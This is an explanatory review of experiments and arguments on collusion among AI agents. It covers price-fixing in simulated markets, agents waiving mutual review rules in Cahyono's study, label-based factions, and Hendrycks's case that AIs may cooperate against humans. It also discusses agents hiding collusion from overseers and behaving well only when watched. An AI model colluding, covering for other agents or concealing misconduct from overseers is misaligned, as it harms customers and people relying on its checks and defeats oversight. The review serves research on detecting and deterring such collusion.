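| A generation | Twelve rounds | A model release, a new prompt, or a user's switch to another agent |
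| A group | None, as there was a single population | One developer's agents, one business's agents, or one person's agents |

Models, prompts and the strategies in agents' memories can all reproduce, but they change at different speeds. A developer updates a model every few months, which changes all the copies at once. A business can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, and an agent can revise its strategy after every sale. The behaviour of agents could therefore evolve while the model they are built on stays the same.

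*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how much agents can evolve through changes to their prompts alone. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered multiplication problems for 25 rounds and earned 100 units per answer. One market fined them 500 units for each wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token, or fragment of text, that they produced. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using reworded copies of the five most profitable agents' prompts. The agents were never told the payment rules or how well they had done.

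Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines but fell from 37% to 10% in the market with token charges, as prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" spread. In a third condition, two agents were removed at random each round, so that prompts changed without selection, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that rewording alone may account for about half the improvement in the market with fines. Vallinder and Hughes had no such condition, and they acknowledge that new Claude agents may have been more generous than their predecessors simply because of how Claude rewrites advice.

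The fall to 10% shows that selection can spread a trait that isn't itself rewarded. No agent was rewarded for wrong answers, but agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Collusion could spread in the same way if agents that earn more for their owners are also more likely to fix prices. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test that, because their agents never interacted.

Vallinder and Hughes suggest that selection among AI agents could come from users, who may switch to agents that serve their peers better, or from developers, who may replace prompts and models that underperform. Training is also a form of selection, since it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. These processes don't follow a shared schedule, so old and new agents will usually coexist.

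### Which agents form the group

The splitting model's prediction depends heavily on what counts as a group. The table applies the model's threshold, *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/(*m* − 2), to three ways of grouping a million agents. A deployment here means the agents that one business runs together.

| Group | Number of groups | Agents in each | *b*/*c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5 | 200,000 | 66,668 |
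| Deployment | 50,000 | 20 | 1.0004 |
| One person's agents | 250,000 | 4 | 1.00002 |

If the group is a developer, competition between groups is far too weak to sustain cooperation inside them. Ten developers would lower the threshold to about 12,500, which is still too high to meet. If the group is a deployment, almost any benefit is enough, although businesses that copy each other's agents raise the threshold much as migrants do. If they made five such copies for each time a deployment multiplied, the threshold would be about 6.

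Adding developers leaves the last two rows unchanged but affects which agents cooperate, because one business can buy its pricing agent from one developer and its purchasing agent from another. Competition between businesses would then favour cooperation between agents from different developers, at least within each business.

The victims also change, because selection between deployments threatens customers more than owners. A business that makes money because its agents jointly mislead customers will keep those agents, and its competitors may copy them, whereas a business whose agents hide each other's mistakes loses money and has a reason to replace them. Selection among agents that serve one person likewise threatens other people more than the user. Vallinder and Hughes imagine an assistant that books many restaurant tables and cancels most of them at the last minute, which suits its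 user but harms the restaurants and other diners.

### Groups of four and groups of 64

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users whose assistants ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user also chose a collective or selfish attitude. The models wrote strategies to match each attitude and turned them into code, so hundreds of agents could play without querying a model for each move.

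The assistants met in random groups of 4 or 64 and played one of three games for 20 rounds. In the public goods game, each contributed unit doubled and the whole group shared it equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gained 2 units if at least half the group contributed. In the common pool game, agents harvested lightly or heavily from a stock that regrew. After four games, each user looked at a random other user and was more likely to copy their model and attitude if they had earned more. This process ran for 2,000 generations and was repeated 100 times for each game and group size.

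| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best. Groups of four preserved a good deal of cooperation in two of the three games, but selfish users took over in all three when groups had 64 members.

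Willis and colleagues think group selection is the likely reason. If half of all users choose the collective attitude, about one in sixteen groups of four will contain only such users, and they will do well enough to attract imitators. A group of 64 will almost never contain only such users. But group size also changes the incentive to cooperate. For each unit contributed to the public good, a contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 units in a group of 64, so a cooperator's net loss is almost twice as large in the larger group. Hanaki and Masiliūnas found that the number of participants and their incentives were similarly confounded in market experiments with people.

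The collapse of cooperation, which Willis and colleagues treat as a danger, can benefit outsiders. If contributing means supporting a price floor, customers are better off when 64 anonymous sellers fail to maintain it. The results for groups of four are less reassuring, because cooperation survived even though those groups mixed models from three developers. However, the simulation did not compare mixed groups with single-developer groups, and agents could not tell whose model they were playing against.

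Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) studied cooperation in pairs, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated 1,000 times. In 500 runs per condition, twelve players, each with one of the three attitudes, then competed until a single attitude had taken over.

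When the three attitudes started with equal numbers, the cooperative one won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral one in the other two. The hardest test started with eight aggressive players out of twelve and reversed one move in ten at random. The aggressive attitude won between 52% and 77% of these runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly exceeded 67%, with two of its three prompts.

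Pairs look more favorable to cooperation than the groups of 64, probably because a player can punish a defector directly. In the larger games, agents saw only how many others had cooperated, so withholding help would have punished cooperators as well. Collusion in a large group therefore seems to depend on agents being able to identify who defected.

In some conditions, the prompt mattered at least as much as the developer, which Zúñiga Bolívar calls the strongest correlate of the outcome. When there were no random errors and aggressive players started in the majority, aggressive players won 12% of runs with Claude's original strategies and 59% after Claude had revised them. No two models differed by that much under the same prompt. Each population contained strategies from only one model, so the study compares developers but doesn't show what happens when their agents interact.

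### What the models leave out

In the splitting model, a lone cooperator first has to take over its own group, where defectors earn more. A developer that changes all its agents at once skips this step. If its agents all help one another, each earns *b* − *c* more than a rival developer's agents that never help, so selection favours helping whenever *b* exceeds *c*, even with only two developers. Identical dispositions therefore raise the risk of collusion within a developer and remove the protection that the splitting model seemed to give a concentrated market, in which two groups of 60 could never sustain cooperation.

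Copies of one model don't always behave identically, because prompts pushed them to opposite extremes in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets. Copies can also share a refusal to collude as easily as a willingness to do so. Claude Opus 5.5 turned down cartels in every vending game it played, so it would presumably turn them down if it ran a thousand shops at once.

Explicit agreements also raise the risk of collusion, mostly between agents from different developers, because copies of the same agent have less need for them. Agents in these selection experiments could not exchange messages. In the collective risk game, the best outcome requires exactly half the group to contribute, and Willis and colleagues note that this is hard to achieve without communication. Agents that could communicate might agree to take turns contributing.

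Foresight can make collusion more or less likely. An agent that expects retaliation may keep to a price floor without having to learn from a price war. One that expects its owner to replace it for colluding may refuse to join, or may join and hide it. Capable agents can reach a deal in one conversation that selection might take many generations to find, so foresight probably raises the overall risk unless people can see what the agents are doing.

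The remaining omission is a human who can remove a colluding model. This lowers the risk, but how far is a matter of dispute.

### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that evolution will tend to produce AIs that cooperate with one another and leave people out. He starts from three conditions that are enough for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three. He calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it.

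He then considers the mechanisms that make animals and people cooperate. Reciprocity requires each side to have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and AIs far more capable than people might have as little reason to cooperate with us, though they could still gain from cooperating with each other. Kin selection favours relatives, and AIs resemble each other more than they resemble humans. Group selection favours groups that perform well, and a group of AIs may perform better without slow human members.

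The point about reciprocity is the most convincing. It fits the earlier example in which an agent that already cooperated with all AIs gained only 5% more opportunities for help by including humans. It also implies that agents would lose this reason to cooperate with people if people had little to offer them. For now, people have a good deal to offer, because they supply agents with computing power, money and permission to act.

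The argument from kinship is weaker because it relies on general resemblance, whereas kin selection depends on sharing the specific trait that leads to helping. Two copies of one model with similar prompts might share that trait, but two agents do not share it merely because both are neural networks. Hendrycks says in an appendix that selfishness does not imply collusion, because an agent may do better to compete with another whose information differs from its own. His evolutionary argument therefore supports collusion among one developer's AIs more strongly than a coalition of all AIs.

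Hendrycks proposes an alliance of AIs with different goals, supported by humans, to restrain any AI that seeks control. He calls it a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace. It would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if its members turned on humanity. He still finds it plausible that such a group would be less risky than a single powerful AI, even though his theory describes AIs siding with each other against humans.

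### Developers and users as breeders

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution under intelligent control can produce docile creatures, as the domestication of animals did. Developers can foresee some effects of a change, copy useful ideas from rivals and replace a whole design at once. This makes AI development less like natural selection, in which small, undirected changes accumulate along separate lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision, or "going feral", could be a grave danger.

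Hendrycks anticipated part of this. Competition limits developers' choices, and a company that selects for restraint in its agents may lose to one that does not. Businesses can also come to depend on agents they would rather remove. An agent that can tell when someone is watching may behave well only then, so selection would remove the agents that get caught misbehaving and leave those that hide it.

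A small calculation shows when removal works. Suppose colluding agents earn 2 units more than honest ones, as in the donation game, and multiply at a rate of 1 + 2*w* against 1. If people remove a fraction *d* of the colluders in each generation, collusion declines when

(1 + 2*w*)(1 − *d*) < 1.

With *w* = 0.001, removing just over 0.2% is enough. With *w* = 0.1, people must remove about 17%. If they catch 20% of clumsy colluders and 5% of discreet ones in this second case, the number of clumsy colluders falls by 4% per generation relative to honest agents, while the number of discreet ones grows by 14%. Removal works well when the pressure to collude is weak, but under strong pressure it can make the remaining collusion harder to detect.

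People must also want to remove the colluders. An owner will probably get rid of agents that conspire against the owner, but may be happy with agents that overcharge customers. In the second case, customers, regulators or the developer would have to act against the agents. Having several developers helps, because customers who discover that one model colludes can switch to another. But colluding models stay on the market as long as any one developer sells them.

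Whether humans still control selection is partly a factual question. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, they think the reproduction of AI systems must remain under complete, centralised human control. A regulator with authority over many developers could in principle provide that control, so it doesn't require limiting development to a single developer.

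Boudry replied that they had overstated how close the danger is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, added that regulators cannot use the distinction until someone can measure when a system has crossed from one scenario to the other. Today's commercial agents seem much closer to the breeder scenario, because developers decide which models to release and users decide which to run. Prompts and strategies that agents rewrite for themselves are harder to classify.

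### Which results carry over

The group-size threshold fits AI agents worst. It gives implausibly high values when each group is a developer, and the first half of its derivation no longer applies when all of a developer's agents change together. The prediction that more developers make collusion within a developer easier to sustain therefore has little support. The models of parochial altruism also fit poorly, because they require groups that fight and replace one another's members. The rule that cooperation spreads when *b*/*c* exceeds the number of neighbours depends on exactly how strategies replace one another, which nobody has measured for AI agents.

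The results about contact between groups fit AI agents better. Gross and colleagues also assumed that agents copy successful strategies, but the incentive they describe does not depend on copying. An agent gains from cooperating with agents it meets often if those agents help cooperators in return. It could work this out for itself, or a business could write it into the agent's prompt.

Some direct evidence from language models suggests that reputation helps sustain cooperation. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only one round of history instead of three, Claude's cooperation increased less and Gemini's gains disappeared. Punishment helped less reliably. When donors could give up units to destroy twice as many of a partner's, Claude populations became richer, while Gemini agents used the option in 14% of encounters and became poorer. Agents that want to run a cartel must also know when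 not to punish one another.

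## Experiments on collusion between models from different developers

A few experiments compare groups that mix different developers' models with groups that use only one developer's, which Willis and colleagues did not do. Most simulate a market. On the whole, models from different developers collude about as readily as copies of one model, although some combinations lead to much lower prices than others.

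### The simulated market

Most of these experiments use the same market. Two or more sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. In every period, each seller's agent sets a price without knowing what the others will charge. A formula then determines how much each seller sells. Cheaper products sell more, a seller that charges a few cents more keeps most of its customers, and some people buy nothing if every price is high. The agents cannot exchange messages. They usually see past prices and their own sales and profits. Their instructions tell them to maximise long-run profit but do not mention collusion.

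Researchers compare the results with two calculated prices. At the competitive price, no seller could earn more in that period by changing its own price. At the monopoly price, the sellers' combined profit is as high as possible. With two sellers, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.93. With four, they are about $1.33 and $2.05. In Lee's example of the temptation to cheat, four sellers charging the monopoly price each earn 0.20 per period. If one cuts its price to $1.50, it earns 0.34 and each of its rivals earns only 0.08.

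The usual same-model baseline is the experiment by Fish and colleagues, in which two GPT-4 agents kept prices above the competitive level in 300-period runs. When they repeated it with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was $1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They also found that avoiding price wars was part of the reason. When they replaced the notes each agent writes for its next turn with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices.

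### Differences in patience, data and algorithm

Keppo and colleagues tested which differences between sellers weaken collusion. Most of their agents ran on a small open model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. They told patient agents to value profit 5% less for each period of delay, and short-sighted agents to ignore future profit. They ran each version of the experiment ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run.

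| The two sellers | Average price | Rise above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one does not | $1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | $1.78 | 21% |
| A language model and a simpler algorithm that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
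| A language model and a simpler algorithm that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |

The effect of unequal patience fits the repeated-game condition, since an agent that ignores the future is not deterred by retaliation. Unequal data worked differently. In one run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60 and did not follow when the rival tried to lead prices up. The rival eventually settled at $1.55, which let it take some of the other agent's customers without provoking a response.

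The simpler algorithm was Q-learning, which learns by trial and error which price has earned the most after each combination of the previous period's prices. The language model held its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning agent kept jumping between prices, so the language model eventually cut its own, and prices in these pairings never settled. For runs that did not settle, the table gives the lower of the two prices in the last period, which may understate what the average customer paid.

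When the larger language model was paired with the smaller one, prices took more than twice as long to settle as they did with two copies of the larger model, but ended at nearly the same level. The larger model held its price fairly steady until the smaller one followed, and then charged slightly less. This pairing is the closest the study comes to mixing developers, but both models had learned from DeepSeek-R1.

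Keppo and colleagues also repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each five times. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, compared with 36% when one was short-sighted and 42% when one lacked data. The researchers interpret the lower prices as collusion weakening again. However, all three average prices, from $2.00 to $2.31, were above the monopoly price of $1.93. Two sellers earn more when both charge $2.00 than when both charge $2.31, so the difference in patience probably helped the sellers as well as their customers.

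### The number of sellers

The same study varied the number of patient sellers from two to five. It reports price rises of 22%, 36%, 11% and 3% respectively, but it measures all of them against the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. For the last two columns below, the competitive price is calculated separately for each number of sellers, using the same demand formula.

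| Sellers | Average price | Reported rise | Competitive price for that number | Rise above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a market of three. Customers paid less when there were four or five sellers, and the five never settled on a stable price. But ordinary competition would produce some of that drop, and even the lowest of the five sellers' prices was well above the competitive level. The result supports the theory that large cartels are harder to hold together, though less strongly than the reported 3% suggests. All the sellers were copies of one model, so the experiment varied the number of sellers but not the number of developers.

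### Four developers in one market

Lee ran markets with four sellers each, using the cheapest current model from each of four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. In four markets, all the sellers used the same model. In six, two sellers used one model and two used another, and in the last, each seller used a different model. Each market ran 20 times for 200 periods. The sellers saw one another's prices but not which model had set them.

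The main measure is the share of the collusive gain that the sellers captured over the last 50 periods. It is 0% if they earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. For comparison, the last column shows the average share that each mixed market's models captured in same-model markets.

| Models in the market | Average price | Share of collusive gain | Average of its same-model markets |
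|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | $1.91 | 79% | – |
| Gemini | $2.29 | 72% | – |
| DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% | – |
| GPT | $2.62 | −15% | – |
| Gemini and Claude | $2.08 | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini and GPT | $2.06 | 35% | 29% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% | 52% |
| Claude and GPT | $1.55 | −4% | 32% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | $1.55 | −11% | 4% |
| All four | $1.41 | 2% | 40% |

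The all-GPT market made no collusive gain, but it wasn't competitive either. In most runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that sellers lost too many customers. Something similar happened in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, where every seller stayed at its opening price of $3.00.

Mixed markets captured 31% of the collusive gain on average and same-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets that combined Gemini with another model captured more than the average for the two models, and the other pairs captured less, but none of these six effects is statistically reliable individually. Only the market with all four models fell significantly below the same-model average, and this result passes only one of Lee's two main tests after correction for seven comparisons. Half of that market's runs ended near the competitive price.

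The four-model result suggests that diversity helps, but it may be due to GPT alone, which kept adjusting its prices. Markets that included GPT settled in only 11 of 100 runs, compared with 102 of 120 runs without it. Mixed markets without GPT settled about as often as same-model ones. A market of Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek would help show whether variety or GPT was responsible, but Lee did not run any three-model markets.

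Mixing looks better when judged by customer outcomes, which Lee scored from 0% at the monopoly price to 100% at the competitive price. Averaging the scores gives 17% for the same-model markets, a little under 50% for the two-model markets and 94% for the market with all four models. Each model has equal weight in all three averages, which makes them comparable, but Lee did not test the differences for statistical significance. Mixing helped customers mainly by correcting GPT's overpricing, and much less by breaking up collusion. GPT charged far too much by itself and less alongside other models. Without the markets that include GPT, customers score 26% in the same-model markets and 33% in the mixed ones.

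### Who raised prices and who profited

Gemini always opened at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50. The opening prices of DeepSeek and GPT varied, averaging $2.74 and $1.87. Prices usually fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing theirs. Market prices then stayed roughly level, and they tended to settle higher in markets with Gemini. Lee calls Gemini an anchor for this reason, although early on it changed its price as actively as most of the others.

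Gemini earned less than its rival when it shared a market with Claude or DeepSeek. With DeepSeek, for example, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and captured 59% of the collusive gain per seller, while DeepSeek charged $1.79 and captured 87%. After the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only 22% of the time, so DeepSeek could keep its advantage. DeepSeek profited in much the same way as the outsiders in the cartel model of d'Aspremont and colleagues. Across the six two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the four-model market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

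Price leadership can also arise between agents from the same developer. Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents different prompts, one stressing profit and the other mentioning that lower prices usually sell more. Both agents kept prices above the competitive level, but the one with the profit-focused prompt charged more and earned less.

A leader may still earn more than it would under competition, as Gemini did with DeepSeek, so it has no obvious reason to stop. But a business that compares models could switch to the one that earns more. If every seller in the Gemini and DeepSeek market switched to DeepSeek, the same-model result suggests that the share of the collusive gain would fall from 73% to 24%. Businesses that choose the most profitable follower could therefore undo the collusion its profits depend on.

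A model that leads with a high price can also stop charging it if a rival keeps undercutting it. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model competing against an algorithm that kept its price just below the model's. The algorithm earned 71% of the combined profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the language model abandoned its high price and both prices fell.

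### Dividing up a market

Sellers can also collude by each specialising in a different product. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied this in markets where two firms choose how much of each of two products to make, and making less of a product raises its price. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, running each pair 15 times under each set of rules. A score from 0 to 4 shows how much further the firms had divided the market than competing firms would.

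| | No rule against collusion | Written ban | Fines and suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-model pairs | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| Mixed pairs | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

Without any rule, the highest score was 3.60, for GPT-5 Mini with Gemini. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no evidence that mixing developers reliably disrupts collusion, or that copies of one model collude more strongly. The score describes who makes what and does not directly measure harm to customers, but the finding agrees with Lee's overall result in a quite different market.

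The rules made far more difference than the mix of models. A written ban in the agents' instructions had little effect on average, but automatic monitoring with fines, and suspension for repeated violations, lowered the score for every pair. Written bans may work better in other settings. Keppo and colleagues found that telling two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion lowered their price from $2.31 to $1.04, close to cost, whereas in the market with two products, GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the ban. The instruction "do not collude" may be clearer to a model that sets one price than to one that decides which products to make.

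### Replacing a colluder

Someone who discovers two agents colluding might replace one of them with a model from another developer. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this in a non-market setting, where two agents check each other's work under a rule about when they may approve it. Approving usually earns more, and over time both agents start to waive the rule for each other. The outsider to this collusion is whoever relies on their checks.

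Cahyono used GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For each model, he saved the histories of 15 pairs that had begun to collude, replaced one agent in each pair with a new agent that had no memory of earlier rounds, and let the pair continue for up to five more rounds. The table shows how often collusion returned while the reward continued, with figures in brackets for how often it formed when both agents were new.

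| Agent that stayed | GPT newcomer | DeepSeek newcomer | Gemini newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 50% (13%) | 80% (33%) | 40% (7%) |
| DeepSeek | 93% (60%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (80%) |
| Gemini | 47% (13%) | 100% (60%) | 87% (27%) |

Collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs (77%) when the newcomer came from another developer, compared with an average of 79% when it was the same model. Which model the newcomer was mattered more. DeepSeek colluded readily with any partner, while GPT and Gemini were slower to collude with each other. The agent that stayed also made a difference: in all six pairings of different models, collusion returned more often with a newcomer than it formed between two new agents of the same mix. In earlier research that Cahyono cites, Q-learning agents stopped colluding when they met a new rival, because each had fitted its prices to a particular partner.

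Replacing one agent worked better after the reward stopped. Newcomers running the same model then never waived the rule, so the pair never colluded, even though the agent that stayed still waived it in 56% to 99% of its decisions. Cahyono did not test newcomers from other developers without the reward.

Models also responded differently to punishment. While the reward continued, a penalty with a message naming the violation cut collusion between GPT agents from 83% of rounds to 19%. The same penalty cut collusion from 100% to only 82% for DeepSeek and 86% for Gemini. A mix of models from different developers could therefore include some that this penalty would deter, which might be enough to prevent collusion that requires every agent to take part.

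These rates may be too high for agents in general, because every history came from a pair that had started colluding within ten rounds. The task also gave the agents an unusual excuse, since they could not fully comply with the rule and still approve anything. When Cahyono changed the task so that they could do both, agents that had been colluding rejected nearly all the faulty work they checked.

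### Why the results seem to disagree

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between agents make collusion fragile, and they recommend encouraging a variety of algorithms. Lee finds that mixing models has little effect on average, as do Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. These conclusions are compatible because the studies vary different things. Collusion clearly weakened when agents differed in how much they valued future profit, what information they had, or whether they were language models. Mixing developers changed none of these. In Lee's markets, all the sellers were language models with the same instructions and the same kind of price history.

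Copies of the same model can also price differently depending on how sellers set them up, as Bichler and colleagues found. Agents that chose a price every period and saw a full record of their rival's prices kept prices high, even in a market where the cheapest seller took every customer. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results and revised their plans every 25 periods ended up near the competitive price. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects. When agents with different set-ups met, one sometimes kept returning to a high price while the other profited by undercutting it, and both prices stayed above cost.

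Two shops using the same model might therefore collude less than two shops using models from rival developers, if only one of the shops sharing a model can see its competitor's prices. More developers would help if they brought different goals or data into the market, but the number of developers does not show whether they do. A new developer could also help by adding a model like GPT-5 nano, which seldom settles, or hurt by adding one like Gemini, which tends to keep prices high. These experiments support Drexler's advice about limited information and opposed objectives more than they support developer diversity in itself.

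### Limits of the experiments

The models were mostly small and cheap, and Lee set reasoning to the lowest level available. Lee expects the ranking of the four models to change as developers release new ones. A more capable model might recognise a partner's strategy sooner, or be better at noticing that it is colluding and should stop. The GPT-5.2 result shows that stronger models can still collude with copies of themselves, but not how they would treat another developer's model. The vending machine contests mixed flagship models, but included too few games to tell how much the mix mattered.

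The instructions were also short. A real business would probably tell its agent about its costs, its customers and the law. Fish and colleagues found that a few harmless-looking phrases changed prices substantially. A real market might therefore be more varied than Lee's if different developers' customers wrote very different instructions, or less varied if they all copied the same template.

In the pricing experiments, the only outsiders were customers, who could respond only by buying less. They could not investigate the sellers, report them or reward an agent that informed on the others. Price collusion also does not need every seller to take part, because a few can keep prices high while others undercut them slightly. A mix of developers could therefore fail to stop price collusion but still protect against collusion that needs everyone to take part, such as inspectors keeping quiet about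 a back door.

The agents also did not know which models they were dealing with. In Cahyono's experiment, the newcomer took over its predecessor's name. The results therefore show how compatible different models' habits are, but not whether an agent would treat another differently if it knew the other's developer.

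## Experiments on which groups AI agents favour

If the agents in the pricing experiments had known who developed their rivals' models, they might have favoured agents from their own developer, which would make collusion easier among agents from the same developer and harder across developers. Or they might have sided with all other AIs against humans, as Hendrycks feared. Several experiments, mostly using simple games or staged office tasks, test whether language models favour either group.

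### Factions by model label

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents tasks that required them to agree. The agents ran on small open models from up to five families: Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Nvidia's Nemotron, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM.

In a game called Leader Election, the group had 20 rounds to give one agent at least three quarters of the votes. In Exclusion, the agents voted one another out until the group was as small as its smallest family had been at the start. Each removal needed about two thirds of the votes. In every round, each agent voted and sent its vote and a short message to two others of its choice. The group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by helping its own family.

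Some groups saw no labels, some saw every agent's true model family, and some saw shuffled labels that gave every agent a false family. Del Giudice and colleagues ran each setting 50 times. They worked out which agents tended to adopt one another's votes, clustered the agents on that basis, and scored how well the clusters matched the families. A score near 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

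| What the agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True labels | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled labels | Labels shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled labels | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

Factions formed in all 24 settings with visible labels and in none of the 12 without. Agents grouped by label rather than by underlying model, so a Qwen agent labelled "Gemma" tended to side with the other agents labelled "Gemma". Factions also formed when the labels were colours such as teal and coral, so the labels did not need to be names with a reputation.

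Visible labels made the groups worse at their tasks. On average, the success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and groups used 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens to reach a decision. The drop in success was largest in Exclusion with twelve agents, where labelled groups succeeded about 39% less often than unlabelled ones. In another test, each group elected a leader whose answer to a hard science question counted as the group's answer. Labels reduced the number of correct answers by about a tenth.

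The agents may have formed these factions out of convenience rather than loyalty. They had to elect or remove somebody with little information, so they could have used the labels as a simple rule, such as removing another family's agents first. If so, the rule worked poorly, since groups without labels agreed more often.

### Whether to hide the labels

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model families from the agents while the software that assigns their work keeps a record of them. This is sensible for a team of programmers or researchers. But hiding them could also remove a barrier to a broad coalition of agents from different developers, because a group that agrees more easily on a leader may also agree more easily on a price floor.

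The barrier does not look very strong, since groups with visible labels still succeeded 81% of the time. This suggests that labels would delay a broad coalition more often than prevent one. Labels could also help agents from the same developer find each other. If one developer supplied most of the agents in a market, those agents could form a majority without partners from other developers.

Visible labels would therefore probably be most useful where collusion needs agents from many developers, such as when every inspector on a mixed panel must stay silent. They would be riskier where one developer's agents can do the harm alone. The games included no outsiders who could be harmed, so they can't show which effect is larger.

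Agents outside a laboratory might also announce their own labels, truthfully or not. Because false labels produced factions too, an agent could perhaps join another developer's faction by falsely claiming that developer's label. An overseer could also use a false label to place an informer in a faction.

### What agents learn from their group

The agents gave up nothing by voting with their own label, which may matter a great deal. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) measured favouritism both when agents had to give something up to show it and when they did not, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the main experiment, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other.

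Each agent then made a series of separate decisions. Chen varied whether the agent could see the labels and the record of the ten rounds, and whether it could keep points for itself. Favouritism is the points the agent gave the member of its own group minus the points it gave the other candidate. The table shows results for seven of the models.

| Model | Effect of label when giving is free | Effect of label when giving is costly | Further effect of history when giving is costly |
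|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The label alone had much less effect when agents could keep the points. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a large effect in the free version, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. History then mattered more, adding between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism in eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models. Agents also extended this favouritism to strangers with their group's label.

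To find out why history mattered, Chen replaced the real record with invented ones. Favouritism almost disappeared in all fifteen OpenAI models when the record showed everyone sharing equally, and reversed when the record showed the agent's own group favouring the other group. The agents were copying the behaviour they had seen. Eleven models could also distinguish individuals from their groups, preferring a generous member of the other group to a stingy member of their own, while the four smallest preferred the stingy member of their own group.

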